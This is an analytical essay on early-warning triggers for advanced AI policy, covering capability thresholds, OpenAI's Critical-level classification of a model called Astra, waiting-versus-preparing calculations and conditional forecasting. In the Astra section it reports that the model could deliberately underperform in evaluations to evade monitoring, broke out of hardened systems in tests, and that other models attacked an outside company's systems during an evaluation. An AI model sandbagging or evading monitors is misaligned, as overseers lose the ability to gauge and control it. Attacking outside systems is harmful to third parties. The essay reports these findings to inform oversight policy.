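Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for rethinking any plan that assumes AGI is far away. One is AI completing multiweek software projects autonomously, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. To use either trigger, a government has to decide who will measure it, what the exact threshold is, and what action follows, and to judge whether there will be enough time for that action to work.

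The software trigger needs to specify a success rate. If "multiweek" means at least 80 hours of skilled work, METR's spring 2026 figures and a four-month doubling time put the trigger date in early 2027 at 50% success and late 2027 at 80%. Officials in a ministry that hadn't chosen a rate could disagree for most of a year about whether the trigger had been met. The ministry would also have to specify whether well-defined test projects count, or only real projects with vague client requirements.

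The research trigger depends on whether "half" means half of the tasks or half of the working hours. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 short tasks that take 15 minutes each and 100 long ones that take 20 hours each. If AI does 900 of the short tasks and none of the long ones, it has automated 82% of the tasks but only 10% of the working hours. Only the companies have the records needed to calculate either figure. Sarma and colleagues expect each company to be reluctant to share such data alone, because of competition and fear of regulators, so they suggest joint commitments or a government-run arrangement. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude leads rose quickly in 2026, so there may not be much time to negotiate one.

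Elsewhere in the same report, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. This warning seems to conflict with their call for explicit triggers, but a government can follow both pieces of advice if the trigger requires a review by a set date but leaves the outcome open. Automatic action makes more sense when the measure is urgent and easy to reverse, such as restricting access to a model while testers examine it.

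### The Astra case

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

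On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and two days later it released GPT-6 Astra.

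OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but that it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra found and used two unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Those examples fall short of "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to make a judgement, and it chose the more cautious classification.

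The classification led to limits on access. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Access to such capabilities then widened quickly. On 5 November OpenAI offered a limited number of customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it says outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* listed NATO, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models.

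This is better than having no trigger, because OpenAI had written down the threshold years earlier and changed what it did when the model reached it. But OpenAI also ran the tests and decided whether the safeguards were good enough for a model it sells. It said it would involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing, but it still made the decision itself.

The classification's share of the delay is also unclear. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models attacked an outside company's systems during an evaluation. Without that accident, the same trigger might have slowed development less.

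The public had 27 days between the first warning and the release. That is enough time for a software company to assign extra staff to fixing flaws, but probably not for a hospital to replace old equipment.

Tests may understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected. OpenAI found this only in adversarial tests, and says Astra generally respects restrictions better than its predecessor. A trigger based on a test score will fail if the model hides its ability, so an agency should also look at other evidence, such as what the model has done in real use.

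### Which policies should wait for evidence

Whether to wait for a warning depends on how often it would come too late. Let $p$ be the chance that a dangerous capability arrives, $C$ the cost of preparing for it, $D$ the damage if it arrives before the preparations are finished, and $m$ the chance that the warning comes too late. Preparing now costs $C$ whatever happens. A government that waits pays for preparation only if the capability is coming, so waiting costs $p(C + mD)$ on average. Waiting is cheaper when

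$$m < \frac{(1-p)\,C}{p\,D}.$$

Take again the testing laboratory that costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20. A forecaster who gives the capability a 10% chance should wait only if the warning would come too late less than 45% of the time. For a forecaster who gives it a 40% chance, the limit is 7.5%. The laboratory takes two years to build, and the Astra warning came less than a month before the release. A late warning therefore seems much more likely than either limit, and both forecasters should start building now. (The formula assumes no false alarms, which would make waiting more expensive.)

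The answer is different for a measure that a government can introduce in a week, since almost any warning would come in time. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by the kind of evidence each should respond to, and their reasoning leads to roughly this division:

| Policy | Evidence to wait for | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring technical staff and building test laboratories | None | They take years to build and are useful on any timeline |
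| Funding research and training scientists | None | Stopping and starting wastes money |
| Restricting a dangerous model | A demonstrated capability, before release | Harm can come early, but restricting harmless models has costs too |
| Paying for retraining and extra unemployment benefits | Measured effects on jobs | Officials can usually see these effects and adjust |
| Passing the laws and setting up the offices to make those payments | None | This takes years of legislative and administrative work |

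The two rows about workers differ in when a government has to act. It can wait for job losses before spending the money, but it has to set up a way to spend it beforehand. Waiting to spend assumes that jobs disappear over years. If AI automated a large share of office work within months, retraining would help little, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

Early action has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Compliance rules favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and limits on open models may concentrate power in a few laboratories. Nobody can count the research that a rule prevented, so this loss is harder to see than an attack that a rule might have stopped. Sarma and colleagues point out that a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. On a smaller scale, some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's models in Daybreak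 Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, or early warning sign, because they would rather watch some false canaries than miss a real one. A low threshold is sensible when the response is a few more hours of monitoring, but much less so when it is a public alarm or a new law, because officials who have responded to several false alarms will probably ignore the next one.

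### Forecasts that depend on the decision

A minister who hears that there is a 30% chance of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals by the end of 2028 also needs to know how much each available policy would change that chance to decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate an outcome separately for each choice.

Suppose forecasters put the chance at 12% if the government pays hospitals to replace old software, and at 28% if it licenses AI developers instead. If an attack would cost 100 units and each policy costs 5, the software programme saves 18 units on average and is clearly worthwhile, while licensing saves 2 and is not. The original 30% fits either conclusion. (Licensing might still be worthwhile for its effect on other dangers.)

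Forecasters have to interpret the condition carefully, because governments tend to act when they are already worried. Imagine that dangerous and calm years are equally likely:

| | Chance that the government adopts the programme | Chance of attack without it | Chance of attack with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Calm year | 20% | 10% | 6% |

The programme cuts the risk of an attack by two-fifths, whether or not the year is dangerous. But the chance of an attack is 25% in years when the government adopts it and 18% in years when it doesn't, because most adoptions happen in dangerous years. A forecaster asked "how likely is an attack, given that the programme exists?" could correctly say 25% and make a useful programme look harmful. One remedy is to ask what would happen if the minister decided by tossing a coin tomorrow, since the result wouldn't depend on how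 dangerous the year is.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because only one choice is made and the forecast for the other can't be checked. An agency can partly make up for this by asking about many small decisions, such as which regions receive a programme first, and comparing the results. For a single large decision like a national licensing law, it has to rely more on the forecasters' reasons.

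### How forecasts and policy affect each other

Analysts should also ask who chose the event being forecast and the assumptions behind the forecast. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the assumptions behind AI policy are rarely neutral and tend to serve particular stakeholders. It wants policymakers to label assumptions as such and test the opposite ones. For example, if a plan depends on steady growth in AI performance, they should ask what the plan would cost if performance stopped improving.

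The choice of warning signs depends on who makes it. OpenAI's framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that improves itself. A trade union would probably have added falling wages. Cremer and Whittlestone's method can't correct such an omission, because somebody has to choose which event to anticipate before the experts start work. They suggest that people affected by AI could help make that choice. Their wider aim is to give citizens time to debate a technology before it arrives, and they cite Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as evidence that this can work.

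A forecast can speed up the development it describes, and it can also make people complacent if it puts AGI far in the future. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that developers could use a map of milestones as a list of what to work on next. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the most useful parts of the map private, but then outsiders can't check them.

An effective warning can make a forecast look wrong, because governments and others may act to prevent what it predicted. If a forecaster predicts a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals and the hospitals respond by replacing their software, the attacks may never come, and her record will look worse than if they had ignored her. She should therefore state both what she expects if nobody acts and what she expects overall.

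Forecasts are often ignored. Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, argues that sophisticated forecasts of AI have had little effect on policy, even among advocates who take the technology seriously. He blames a shortage of people who turn predictions into political strategy. He thinks advocates in 2023 could have foreseen, for instance, that growing economic uses of AI would weaken governments' interest in safety rules, and that compute thresholds would become less precise, which contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. That judgment is partly hindsight, and better forecasts might not have overcome opposing commercial and geopolitical interests.

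His more useful point is that AI policy tends to change during short windows, for example after the first serious misuse or the first visible job losses, and that it is too late to start preparing once a window has opened. He therefore wants each advocacy organisation to bet on one prediction and choose its allies, staff and proposals accordingly. Some organisations would become nearly obsolete when events went another way, but others would be ready.

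A government can't make that kind of bet, because it is responsible whatever happens. It can instead prepare several measures, each with its own trigger. For a trigger like OpenAI's Critical level, it might draft an order giving hospitals early access to defensive tools, list the officials who have to approve it, and set a budget for the first month.
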